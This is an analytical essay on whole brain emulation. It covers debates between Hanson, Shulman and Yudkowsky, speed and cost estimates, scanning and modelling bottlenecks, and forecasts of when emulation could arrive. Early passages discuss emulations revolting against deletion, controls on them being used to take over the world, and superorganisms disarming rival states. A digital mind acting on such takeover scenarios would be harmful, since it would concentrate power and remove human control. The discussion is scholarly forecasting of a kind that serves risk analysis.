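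In a second post, on the eviction of emulations, Shulman used the economy Hanson describes to argue against him. In Shulman's example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice run in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one she knows, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, will do the job for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to delete them. They have strong reason to revolt, and many other emulations, who expect the same treatment soon, have reason to help them. Shulman argued that if owners can reliably prevent such a revolt, somebody could use the same controls to take over the world.

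Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor societies had often accepted early death and extreme inequality, usually without a totalitarian government. He also proposed milder controls. Owners could phase in new versions so that rebels found it hard to coordinate, train copies of one person in several skills so that they didn't all become obsolete together, or retire old copies to a cheap, slow virtual world. Shulman asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use such methods to take control. Hanson didn't give a number, but asked for the detailed model behind the worry. Shulman said he had one, but it would need several more posts.

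They never agreed on who would hold power, but they disagreed less about pace than their debate suggests. In Hanson's peaceful alternative, human wages collapse and economic output might double every month. That transition would not be slow for someone with a job and no savings, even if a hundred firms shared the profits.

### Selecting, training and altering copies

Copies can also become more productive without anyone understanding how a brain works, most simply through the choice of whom to copy. Hanson expects that firms could pick a few hundred people from seven billion, mostly for ability, conscientiousness and adaptability, and that copies of them would make up most of the new workforce.

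Two years after the exchange, Shulman (2010) went much further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Human productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An owner could save an emulation at its sharpest moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The gain is one-off, however, because the copies never work better than the emulation did at its best.

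Gains from training could accumulate. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them, keep the best and use them as the starting point for the next round. Programmers could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Selecting the helpful changes over many rounds would be an evolutionary search over modified brains, and it could produce copies with abilities beyond the human range.

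The strongest answer to the argument from quality is that natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked, so people might also improve emulations by trial and error without understanding them. But trial and error improves whatever the test measures. Emulations selected for problem-solving may solve problems better but care less about other people, and nobody would know which change was responsible.

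The search would also be slow if testing is slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project needs 20 rounds of testing, and each round takes a year of an emulation's own experience to show whether a change has made it smarter and left it sane. The search would take 20 years at human speed, four years at five times human speed, and about a week at 1,000 times. Testing a thousand variants per round would use half the world's chips at Binder's central estimate, so that too has to wait until emulations need less computing power.

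Yudkowsky suspected that making emulations run on less computation and making them better were the same problem. Hanson expected engineers to cut the computation by several orders of magnitude easily, and Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers would only be removing waste. He seems right about the early savings, since a programmer can, for example, make an emulation event-driven without knowing what its neurons are computing. Yudkowsky's objection has more force for savings that depend on replacing whole circuits with something simpler.

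Most people would refuse to take part in a programme that deletes them when a trial fails. Shulman therefore thinks competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for shared aims. A country that allowed superorganisms might outgrow its rivals within months and then disarm them. It might also be more willing to fight, since a group that can replace its members from saved copies has less to fear from losing 90% of them.

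But superorganisms could also slow things down. Shulman suggests that rival states could enforce a treaty against dangerous experiments with joint inspection teams made up of trusted copies, restarted regularly from saved states to keep their loyalties from drifting. Emulations might still end the slow period by building superhuman AI, which is one reason Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls emulation "not a stable resting point".

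### How fast an emulation could think

Many of the fast scenarios assume that emulations think much faster than people. Hanson thinks it reasonable to assume that an emulation's cost would be roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. An owner who could afford 1,000 copies at human speed could then instead run one copy about 1,000 times faster. The single fast copy would be more useful when each step of the work depends on the last.

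The 2022 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran much slower than a human brain. At the slower of its two speeds, it would need five days for an hour of thought. Binder thinks better hardware and software could make emulations faster than humans, but only up to about five times as fast, because chips need time to communicate. Reaching that limit would require running a more complicated model roughly 300 to 600 times faster than the 2022 simulation ran.

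Communication between chips becomes a problem at higher speeds, because one emulation is spread over thousands of them. Binder's model brain updates its neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, which leaves 100 microseconds for each update at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. At 1,000 times, it leaves a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Thousands of chips with their cooling and power supplies would be hard to fit into that space, and network equipment adds further delays. Programmers could relax the limit somewhat by having distant chips exchange data less often than every update, since signals in a real brain also take time to travel between neurons.

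Hanson considers the speed of light only as a limit on meetings between emulations. He estimates that two emulations running 16 times faster than people could meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay if they were within 1,000 kilometres of each other. At 256 times, the distance falls to 60 kilometres, and at 16 million times, to one metre. The parts of a single brain have to coordinate much more tightly than people in a meeting, so the speed of light should constrain a single emulation at much lower speeds than it constrains meetings. Binder's ceiling therefore looks more plausible than Hanson's for the first emulations. A later one that fitted on a few chips might run much faster.

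Faster thought also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect. If a fraction p of the work is thinking, and thinking becomes k times faster, the work as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. For research that is 80% thinking, thought that is five times faster makes the work about 2.8 times faster. Thought that is 1,000 times faster only raises this to about 5, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

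| Share of the work that is thinking | Thought 5 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 |

The same law weakens an older argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of their designers' work, and the designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Chalmers notes that physics would stop this at some point. But if a fifth of the work is building and testing hardware, and faster computers can't speed that part up, each doubling takes at least 0.4 years, or about five months. That is still very fast, but it gives people some time between doublings.

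The share of research time spent thinking varies by subject. Drug trials and chip factories involve a lot of waiting. Research on emulations could be near the bottom of the table, because its experiments are also emulations and speed up along with the researchers. If thought ran 1,000 times faster, self-improvement could therefore go much faster than the rest of science. Under Binder's ceiling the difference is small, because even research that is 99% thinking would go less than five times faster.

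## Why emulation might arrive abruptly

The arguments about chips, copies and speed all start from a working emulation, but Grace's doubt about Bostrom's claim concerned the moment just before that. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace compared the possible jump to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology. People could get better at picking locks every year and still have no nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. Similarly, people who copy the brain could skip building weaker versions because evolution has already designed it.

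Christiano replied that engineers who want a machine that does X normally first build one that does almost X, and they understand why it works. He guessed that emulation was particularly likely to produce a big jump, if brain imaging and computing became good enough while neuroscience stayed poor. But he thought the same reasoning made emulation less likely, because whatever people learned from the brain along the way might speed up AI first.

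### Three components and one date

In his 2012 talk, Hanson listed what an emulation needs: a great deal of fast computing, a fine enough scan and a good model of each type of cell. An argument for an abrupt arrival follows from that list and two further premises:

1. An emulation needs scanning, modelling and computing together.
2. Any two of these are worth little without the third.
3. They will probably be ready at different times.

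If all this is right, emulation is nearly useless until the last component is ready, and then its value jumps.

Few people would dispute that an emulation needs all three, but it is more doubtful that any two are worth little without the third. Without models, a scan is an enormous picture of a brain. Models describe cells in general, so a scan is still needed to show how a particular person's cells connect. Scientists would want either one, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a complete parts list of the brain would be immensely useful for research, but neither a scan nor models alone could do anyone's job.

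Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning and "functionalization" (working out how the scanned parts behave) as largely independent problems. Chip makers mostly serve other customers, so nothing obvious would make scanning, functionalization and computing hardware ready at the same time. To see how far apart they might be by chance, suppose each date is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 2030 and 2060. On average, the earliest would come in mid-2037, the middle one at the start of 2045 and the latest in mid-2052. The range is invented, but gaps of several years are normal when three dates are largely independent.

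This argument draws on several sources. Hanson identified the component technologies and, in 2008, gave the price at which emulations start to matter, and Grace described the jump. According to the reading group's notes, Bostrom pointed out that the order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people get, so it is a little surprising that he thought abrupt progress was possible only for AI.

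If S, M and C are the dates when scanning, modelling and computing are ready, emulation arrives at

T = max(S, M, C).

Emulation arrives only when scanning, models and computing are all ready. Computing counts as ready here when an hour of an emulated person's work costs no more than an hour of the real person's. If models will be ready in 2050, funding better microscopes that bring scanning forward from 2045 to 2040 doesn't make emulation arrive sooner.

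### If computing comes last

A project with a scan and good models could run an emulation long before it was worth paying for. Hanson (2008) argues in *Emulations Go Foom* that an emulation that costs more than any human wage has little direct value, whereas exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

At Binder's 2026 prices an emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional on $200 an hour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cost halves every two years. The number of years until the two cost the same is then

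2 × log₂(cost ratio),

or 10.6 years for a ratio of 40 and 15.3 years for a ratio of 200. Throughout those 11 to 15 years the emulation would exist, and anyone could plot its price.

Employers would switch to emulations at different times. An emulation would become competitive with somebody who earns $5,000 an hour after one and a half to six years, and with somebody who earns $25 an hour after 17 to 21 years. Emulations would therefore enter the highest-paid jobs first and spread to lower-paid ones over about 15 years. This looks like the slow transition Bostrom had in mind.

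Two things could shorten the decline in costs. First, Hanson expected easy savings once an emulation worked. A hundredfold saving is worth about 13 years of falling hardware costs, so if engineers found one in the first year, emulations could go from uneconomical to cheap almost at once. Binder's prices already include some of the obvious savings. Second, in answer to a question about computing costs in 2012, Hanson suggested that computers may improve faster in a faster-growing economy, because progress may depend on how many of them people make and use. That would speed up the later part of the decline, after emulations had begun to pay for themselves.

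### If scanning or modelling comes last

Now suppose that computing is ready in 2035 but the models aren't ready until 2050. With the same halving time, costs halve seven and a half times in those 15 years, so a budget that would have paid for one emulation in 2035 pays for 2^7.5, or about 180, in 2050. The dates and the halving time are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to both. The budget would pay for 32 emulations if costs halved every three years, and nearly 33,000 if they halved every year.

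The difference from the previous case is easiest to see in what an employer saves by replacing a $200-an-hour professional.

| Years since an emulation's running cost fell to $200 an hour | Cost per hour | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $50 | $150 |
| 8 | $12.50 | $187.50 |
| 15 | $1.10 | $198.90 |

If computing is last, employers go through every row in turn. If the models are 15 years late, they start at the bottom one. (The table holds the professional's wage at $200. In practice it would start to fall as soon as the copies went on sale.)

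Whether scanning or modelling is late makes no difference to the hardware, but it might matter to the people involved. If modelling is late, laboratories could already have scans of many brains in storage, and one modelling success could quickly turn them all into emulations. If scanning is late, emulation has to wait until one brain has been scanned, and outsiders can at least track how much of it is done.

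Even if people can follow a brain scan's progress, it might finish abruptly. A commenter in the 2014 discussion noted that the Human Genome Project spent most of its time improving its technology and then sequenced the largest share of the genome in its final year. A brain-scanning project that doubled its capacity every year would have about seven-eighths of the brain left to scan three years before finishing, and about half left one year before finishing.

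Investors could also lengthen the wait. Hanson thought society might gain from a project with a 1% chance of success once it cost about a trillion dollars. He didn't expect anyone to pay for it at that price, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims and no investor could tell which to believe. Dozens of groups would try once the cost fell to a billion. If it also halved every two years, it would take 20 years to fall from a trillion to a billion. Computing would get about a thousand times cheaper in the meantime, and the eventual jump would be that much bigger.

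### A trained adult on the first day

Copying gives a second reason to expect an abrupt arrival. Hanson observed in the 2012 talk that training a person takes a childhood and a young adulthood, whereas the owner of a robot can train one and make millions of copies. An emulation is already trained when it arrives, so if a project scans a surgeon with 20 years' experience, every copy has that experience. Making a second surgeon takes only as long as copying the file, which at Binder's estimate of 3.5 petabytes is about eight hours over a one-terabit-per-second link.

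If scanning or modelling is the last technology to be ready, copying makes the resulting jump much larger. A laboratory with spare hardware for 180 emulations could fill all of it from one scan. Without copying, it would have to scan a new brain for each emulation, and the spare hardware would be of little use.

Copying alone can't make emulation more abrupt than AI, because trained AI models can be copied too. Hanson attributed this advantage to robots and software in general, and AI companies already train a model once and run many thousands of instances of it.

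The first copied person, such as a surgeon, would be good at a job immediately. AI companies, by contrast, have sold copies of weaker models for years, and each generation has been somewhat better than the last, so customers have had time to get used to copied labour while it was still bad at most jobs. An AI company also usually has to pay for more training to get a more capable model, whereas the surgeon's parents, teachers and employers have already provided the surgeon's training.

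AI has the advantage in range of skills. A single language model can answer questions about surgery, contract law and plumbing, but a copied surgeon can't draft a contract. The project would have to scan a lawyer as well, or send one copy of the surgeon to law school. If emulations could form lasting memories, that copy could finish a three-year course in about seven months at Binder's maximum of five times human speed. The "unlimited trained workers" would therefore at first work only in the occupations covered by the first few scans. Other occupations would follow over months or years.

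### A poor first version

All of this assumes that the first emulation works well. It could easily be slow, faulty or mentally unstable, in which case its value might rise gradually.

Slowness matters most if computing is the last component to be ready, because the project then can't simply buy more chips, while faults matter most if modelling is last. For example, the first emulation might become confused after an hour, the next version after a day and a third after a month. All three have a scan, a model and a computer, but emulation becomes more useful in steps as the models improve. Yudkowsky worried about a slower fault, in which copies that seemed nice at first gradually went insane.

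An unstable emulation could still be valuable if its owner can restart it. Hanson describes a plumber who begins each day by making a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one copy then end, and the remaining one has the rest of the day off. An emulation that stays sane for only three hours could work this way, perhaps restarting from the same saved state every morning, but it couldn't do research that builds on last month's results.

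The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was similarly flawed but useful. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that it took 16 hours to send 98 words and stopped working after about a month. A ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. But the cable carried short messages far faster than any ship, since even the fastest took over a week. The next working cable came eight years later. An equally bad emulation would be a sudden and very public success, but for years it would make little difference to most employers.

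Emulation could arrive abruptly even though scanning and modelling will almost certainly improve gradually. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model of the brain has to get 100 separate features of its cells right, and that researchers have the same chance of getting each one right. The table shows how likely the whole model is to work if a single mistake ruins it and if it can tolerate up to five mistakes.

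| Chance of getting each feature right | No mistakes allowed | Up to five allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 62% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | Almost 100% |

In both columns, models that are 90% right nearly always fail, but a modest further improvement makes success likely. Tolerance for errors makes this change happen earlier, but it is still abrupt.

The table allows only success and failure, but a real brain might behave differently. People often keep much of their ability after a small stroke, which suggests that a copy with some damaged parts could still be useful. But a model that made every neuron slightly too excitable might only have seizures. Nobody knows which kind of error would dominate in an early emulation.

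Christiano raised a related doubt, that there is a continuum between understanding the brain and copying it blindly. Researchers who understood more could run cheaper emulations, or reproduce some human abilities before they could emulate a whole person. Grace agreed about the continuum but still expected a jump along much of it, wherever copying was a big part of the work. Grace suggested that a better analogy would be many locked boxes, where people get the whole technology once their lock-picking and understanding are together sufficient.

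### How often technologies have jumped

In 2014 Grace wondered whether progress was as smooth as it seemed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and colleagues expanded until 2020, addresses this question. They mainly wanted to know whether AI would advance abruptly, but the history applies equally to emulation.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. It also called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

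They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

All 14 of the large, robust jumps came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and an Egyptian pyramid.

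AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it examined. That is too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They describe it as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies and counts 12 with big discontinuities. It guesses that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer inspection, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and adds that even this may be too high. The 32% also counts jumps at any point in the period examined for each trend. The average trend had large, robust jumps at a rate of only about one per thousand years.

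The rarity of jumps is weaker evidence against one when there is a specific reason to expect it. Two of the ten events happened for much the same reason that the last-component argument gives. Planes got faster and flew further almost every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to make the crossing, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Range was the last component, so sixteen years of improvement in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

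The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, is an even closer match. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach an extremely high speed early on to cross an ocean. Grace puts the minimum for the shortest Atlantic crossing at about 7,000 knots, while the fastest plane in AI Impacts' record for the crossing flew at 288 knots. A missile could not have crossed the Atlantic only slightly faster than a plane, just as, on the last-component argument, an emulation could not be only slightly useful. Grace adds that somebody who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted the jump.

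Other results from the same study are evidence against a sudden jump in the value of emulations. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that approximated what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Six trends is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that engineers can often make a large jump in one feature without a similar jump in usefulness. The first emulation might similarly be a faithful copy of a person but cost $40,000 an hour to run.

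Whether a jump counts as abrupt also depends on what is being measured. AI Impacts (2019) does not count a jump that makes up for a century of stalled progress, because it only returns a trend to where people expected it to be. The usefulness of emulations has no past trend to extrapolate, but broader measures do, such as how much skilled work a machine can do for $200. AI has been raising that amount. If AI can already do a surgeon's job for a dollar an hour in 2050, an emulation that arrives that year at $1.10 an hour will not raise it further, however suddenly its makers got it to work.

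## Which part of emulation will be ready last

If computing is the last component to be ready, the first emulation will run alone on an expensive machine. If scanning or modelling is last, spare hardware will already be available. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the probabilities of these cases by running a program 100,000 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and recording when emulation arrived in each run.

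### Sandberg's odds

In this model, emulation arrives once scanning, neuroscience and computing are all ready. Computing is ready when some project can afford enough of it to emulate a brain at whatever level of detail turns out to be necessary.

| Input | What Sandberg assumed |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Most likely around the detailed electrical behaviour of cells |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale |
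| Price of computing | Past trends continue, then level off |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Any time in the next 30 years |
| Time from then to a working scan | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then to adequate neuroscience | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

He ran the model on two sets of historical computing prices. The dates below cover only the runs in which emulation arrived at all.

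| | Main data set | Older data set |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% |

The median moved by only five years, but the most common bottleneck changed from hardware to neuroscience, so the model is poor evidence about whether hardware will be last. It is also weak evidence that scanning won't be last. When hardware wasn't last, neuroscience was last about four times in five with the main data and three times in four with the older data. But this result follows largely from the inputs, in which scanning and neuroscience start together and neuroscience has a much wider spread.

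Sandberg also estimated how many emulations a project could run for $1 million when the technology first arrived, which he thought was roughly the price at which they would compete with people. If hardware was the last part to be ready, the number was between a thousandth and one. If scanning or neuroscience was last, it could be far higher. The densest half of the runs stayed below 1,000, but a long tail extended into the billions and beyond. The most extreme cases combined an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them.

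He warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. The model also left out the cost of energy, although in some runs a single emulation needed more electricity than the world was producing. Twelve years later, there is better evidence for some of the inputs.

Existing computers can run the human-scale models that neuroscientists know how to write, but they aren't powerful enough to run a faithful copy of a brain if it needs the level of electrical detail that Sandberg thought it most likely would.

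### Scanning a whole brain

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. Researchers have also completed connectomes for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece is about the same size, or less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 neurons.

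Most of these maps come from electron microscopes, which image slices of tissue tens of nanometres thick. Software then traces neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, on doing this for a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the traces by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

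Expansion microscopy lets researchers see synapses with an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. They infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells, which can enlarge it about 20 times. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which matters for emulation because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry.

Binder has estimated how long each method would take for a human brain, which is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's.

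| Method | Machine-years for one human brain | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed of a recent experiment | 900,000 | No estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with 56 times faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The experiment behind the middle row covered a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. The last row uses the speed of a different instrument, which has imaged whole mouse brains. That instrument resolves details of about 250 nanometres, but tracing every neuron requires about 20. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a new lens and stronger expansion could bring it to between 50 and 150, which is still too coarse. Nobody has yet shown the combination of speed and resolution that would make a human scan cost $4 billion.

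The 16,000 machine-years also cover only one pass over the tissue. Binder says that each pass can show four to six proteins. If a good model needed 20, the microscopes would have to make four or five passes, which would take 64,000 to 80,000 machine-years. Schons mentions that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels.

Correcting the traces is a separate problem. In the human sample, experts spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron, which Binder scales up to 300 billion hours for a whole brain. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. A similar reduction would still leave nearly four billion hours, enough work to occupy almost two million people full-time for a year. The research organisation E11 Bio instead labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can match the broken pieces of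 a cell. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

Schons says many experts expect to solve proofreading soon. He now thinks a full mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere he says the low hundreds of millions. Either figure is a small fraction of Wellcome's total from three years earlier. A human scan remains a gigantic job, but people know roughly how to do it and can speed it up by buying more microscopes.

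### Rules for milliseconds and rules for months

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but that isn't enough to predict how they affect one another. In a worm study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers switched on neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

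Modellers therefore need recordings of living brains as well as scans of dead ones. Nobody has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best attempts have recorded about half of a worm's neurons and perhaps 80% of a young zebrafish's. In mice, the most recorded at once is about one million neurons out of 70 million, sampled twice a second. In people, a single probe can record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery.

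Recording a whole mammal brain may never be practical, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can't see individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure predicts behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying this to scans of larger brains. But they describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

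The difficulty also depends on how long a modeller wants the copy to stay accurate, as Binder's breakdown shows.

| Process | Timescale | What modellers know |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's electrical response | Milliseconds | The equations, after decades of experiments |
| Brief changes in a synapse's strength | Up to seconds | Somewhat less |
| Lasting changes in a synapse's strength | Minutes to hours | Models that fit laboratory tests but may fail in a normally active brain |
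| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Least of all |

The last two rows are the update rules. To work them out, researchers want to compare the same synapses before and after an animal learns something. But the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can look only once. They can measure cells in a dish repeatedly, but a dish is a very different environment from a brain.

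Small errors in the update rules could matter a lot. Binder points out that benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore talk sensibly at first, but its thinking might drift over time. This is an argument from analogy, since nobody has an emulation to test.

Binder suggests growing neurons in a laboratory, stimulating them and measuring how they change. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements modellers would need, so Binder leaves open whether this work or scanning would delay emulation.

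The update rules look more likely to be ready last. A project that is short of scans can buy more microscopes, but more equipment doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the right rules. Sandberg made a similar point in 2014. He called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate because researchers can't tell what kind of problem they have until they are well into the work.

### Worms, flies and mice

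Researchers cannot yet emulate simple animals, which makes it harder to believe that they only need to scale up to emulate a human. Zanichelli and colleagues review the main attempts at animal emulation.

| Animal | Model | What it can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 300 neurons | BAAIWorm, 2024 | Move a virtual body in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical | More than half the neurons, learning and most other behaviour |
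| Fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons | Shiu and colleagues' model, 2024 | Predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming | A body, learning, resting activity and most effects of signalling chemicals |
| Mouse, 70 million neurons | Allen Institute's model of visual cortex, 2020 | Reproduce many responses to moving patterns | More than 99% of the brain's neurons |

Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its nervous system sends signals to the body and gets none back. BAAIWorm, a later model, has feedback from the body. Its makers adjusted the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't show that they found the worm's own settings.

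Schons blames the delay in emulating the worm on the difficulty of recording its neurons. A crawling worm bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, and its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second. Some larger animals are easier to study. That explanation is a fair answer to critics who think the delay proves emulation impossible, but it isn't very encouraging for human emulation, because human neurons are harder to record than a worm's.

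The fly model is the most impressive result. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons and treated each neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and fires. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. When they activated the virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend its mouthparts. Across 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, the model agreed with experiments 91% of the time. That suggests wiring alone can explain a lot about simple reflexes. (Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors and declares a financial interest in a company called Eon Systems.)

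The model still covers only a few reflexes. Its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had built a whole-brain fly model with normal resting activity.

Other groups have built virtual fly bodies that walk and fly realistically. But in the most agile of these, the movements come from an artificial neural network that was trained to imitate real flies and doesn't use the fly's wiring. A video of a convincing virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly. One would need to know whether the copied brain controls the legs, and whether the fly can do things its makers didn't train it to do.

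Some of the missing data may come from larval zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish during a range of tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons expected its connectome in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, modellers could test how well they can predict a neuron's activity from its structure.

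Researchers have modeled only parts of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute's model contains about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones. Later researchers found that its electrical currents didn't match those in real mice and had to adjust its connections. Another group trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching films. It predicts how their neurons respond to new films, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation, not an emulation.

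### Dates and costs without advanced AI

Schons led the project behind the 2025 report and gives his own forecasts in the essay.

| Brain | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they assume somebody first succeeds with a small animal. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten more years and a human one 20 to 50 more, which would put the human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's median of 2064 is well within that range.

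The human budget also seems to depend on scanning becoming much cheaper. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons extrapolates from current equipment costs and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. At that rate, even $20 billion would take 40 years. Sandberg's model capped spending on computers but not on scanners, which now look like the larger expense.

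The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away and calls it "a matter of when, not if". It accompanied the 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write, so it isn't an independent forecast.

Schons doubts that AI will bring these dates forward very much. He says that it will greatly speed up some steps, but that emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue that reacts at its own pace.

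Schons also expects the first human model to be generic, because its makers would have to combine data from many brains. A generic model would not be a person emulation and might have no profession. If he is right, the first human model would come before the emulation of a trained adult, which is what makes an abrupt arrival more likely.

### Dates and costs with advanced AI

Binder thinks AI will reach human level before anyone emulates a human, and so asks how quickly a superintelligent AI could finish developing emulation. It could design the experiments and correct the neuron traces almost at once, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue.

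| Step | Binder's estimate |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons behave, including the update rules | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and compare it with real mice | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start. Even if simulations replaced most experiments, Binder expects researchers to need at least one batch of neurons to check the results. Researchers would try a mouse next, because scanning destroys the brain, and if they had failed to label an important protein, they couldn't go back and look. A cautious team might try monkeys as well.

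More microscopes can speed up the human scan. A scan that takes 16,000 machine-years would need about 64,000 microscopes to finish in three months. More microscopes wouldn't shorten the tissue preparation, which would still take several weeks.

Binder puts the total at about six months if almost everything works first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment. A delay of more than 12 months is more likely. The shortest times in the table add up to seven months and the longest to 20, so finishing in six would require some steps to overlap.

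Even 20 months may be too short to gather evidence that the copy will stay sane. At Binder's top speed, five times that of a human, a copied person would need more than ten weeks to live through one year. If the copy became unstable after eight simulated months, the team would have to find and fix the fault, then restart the test.

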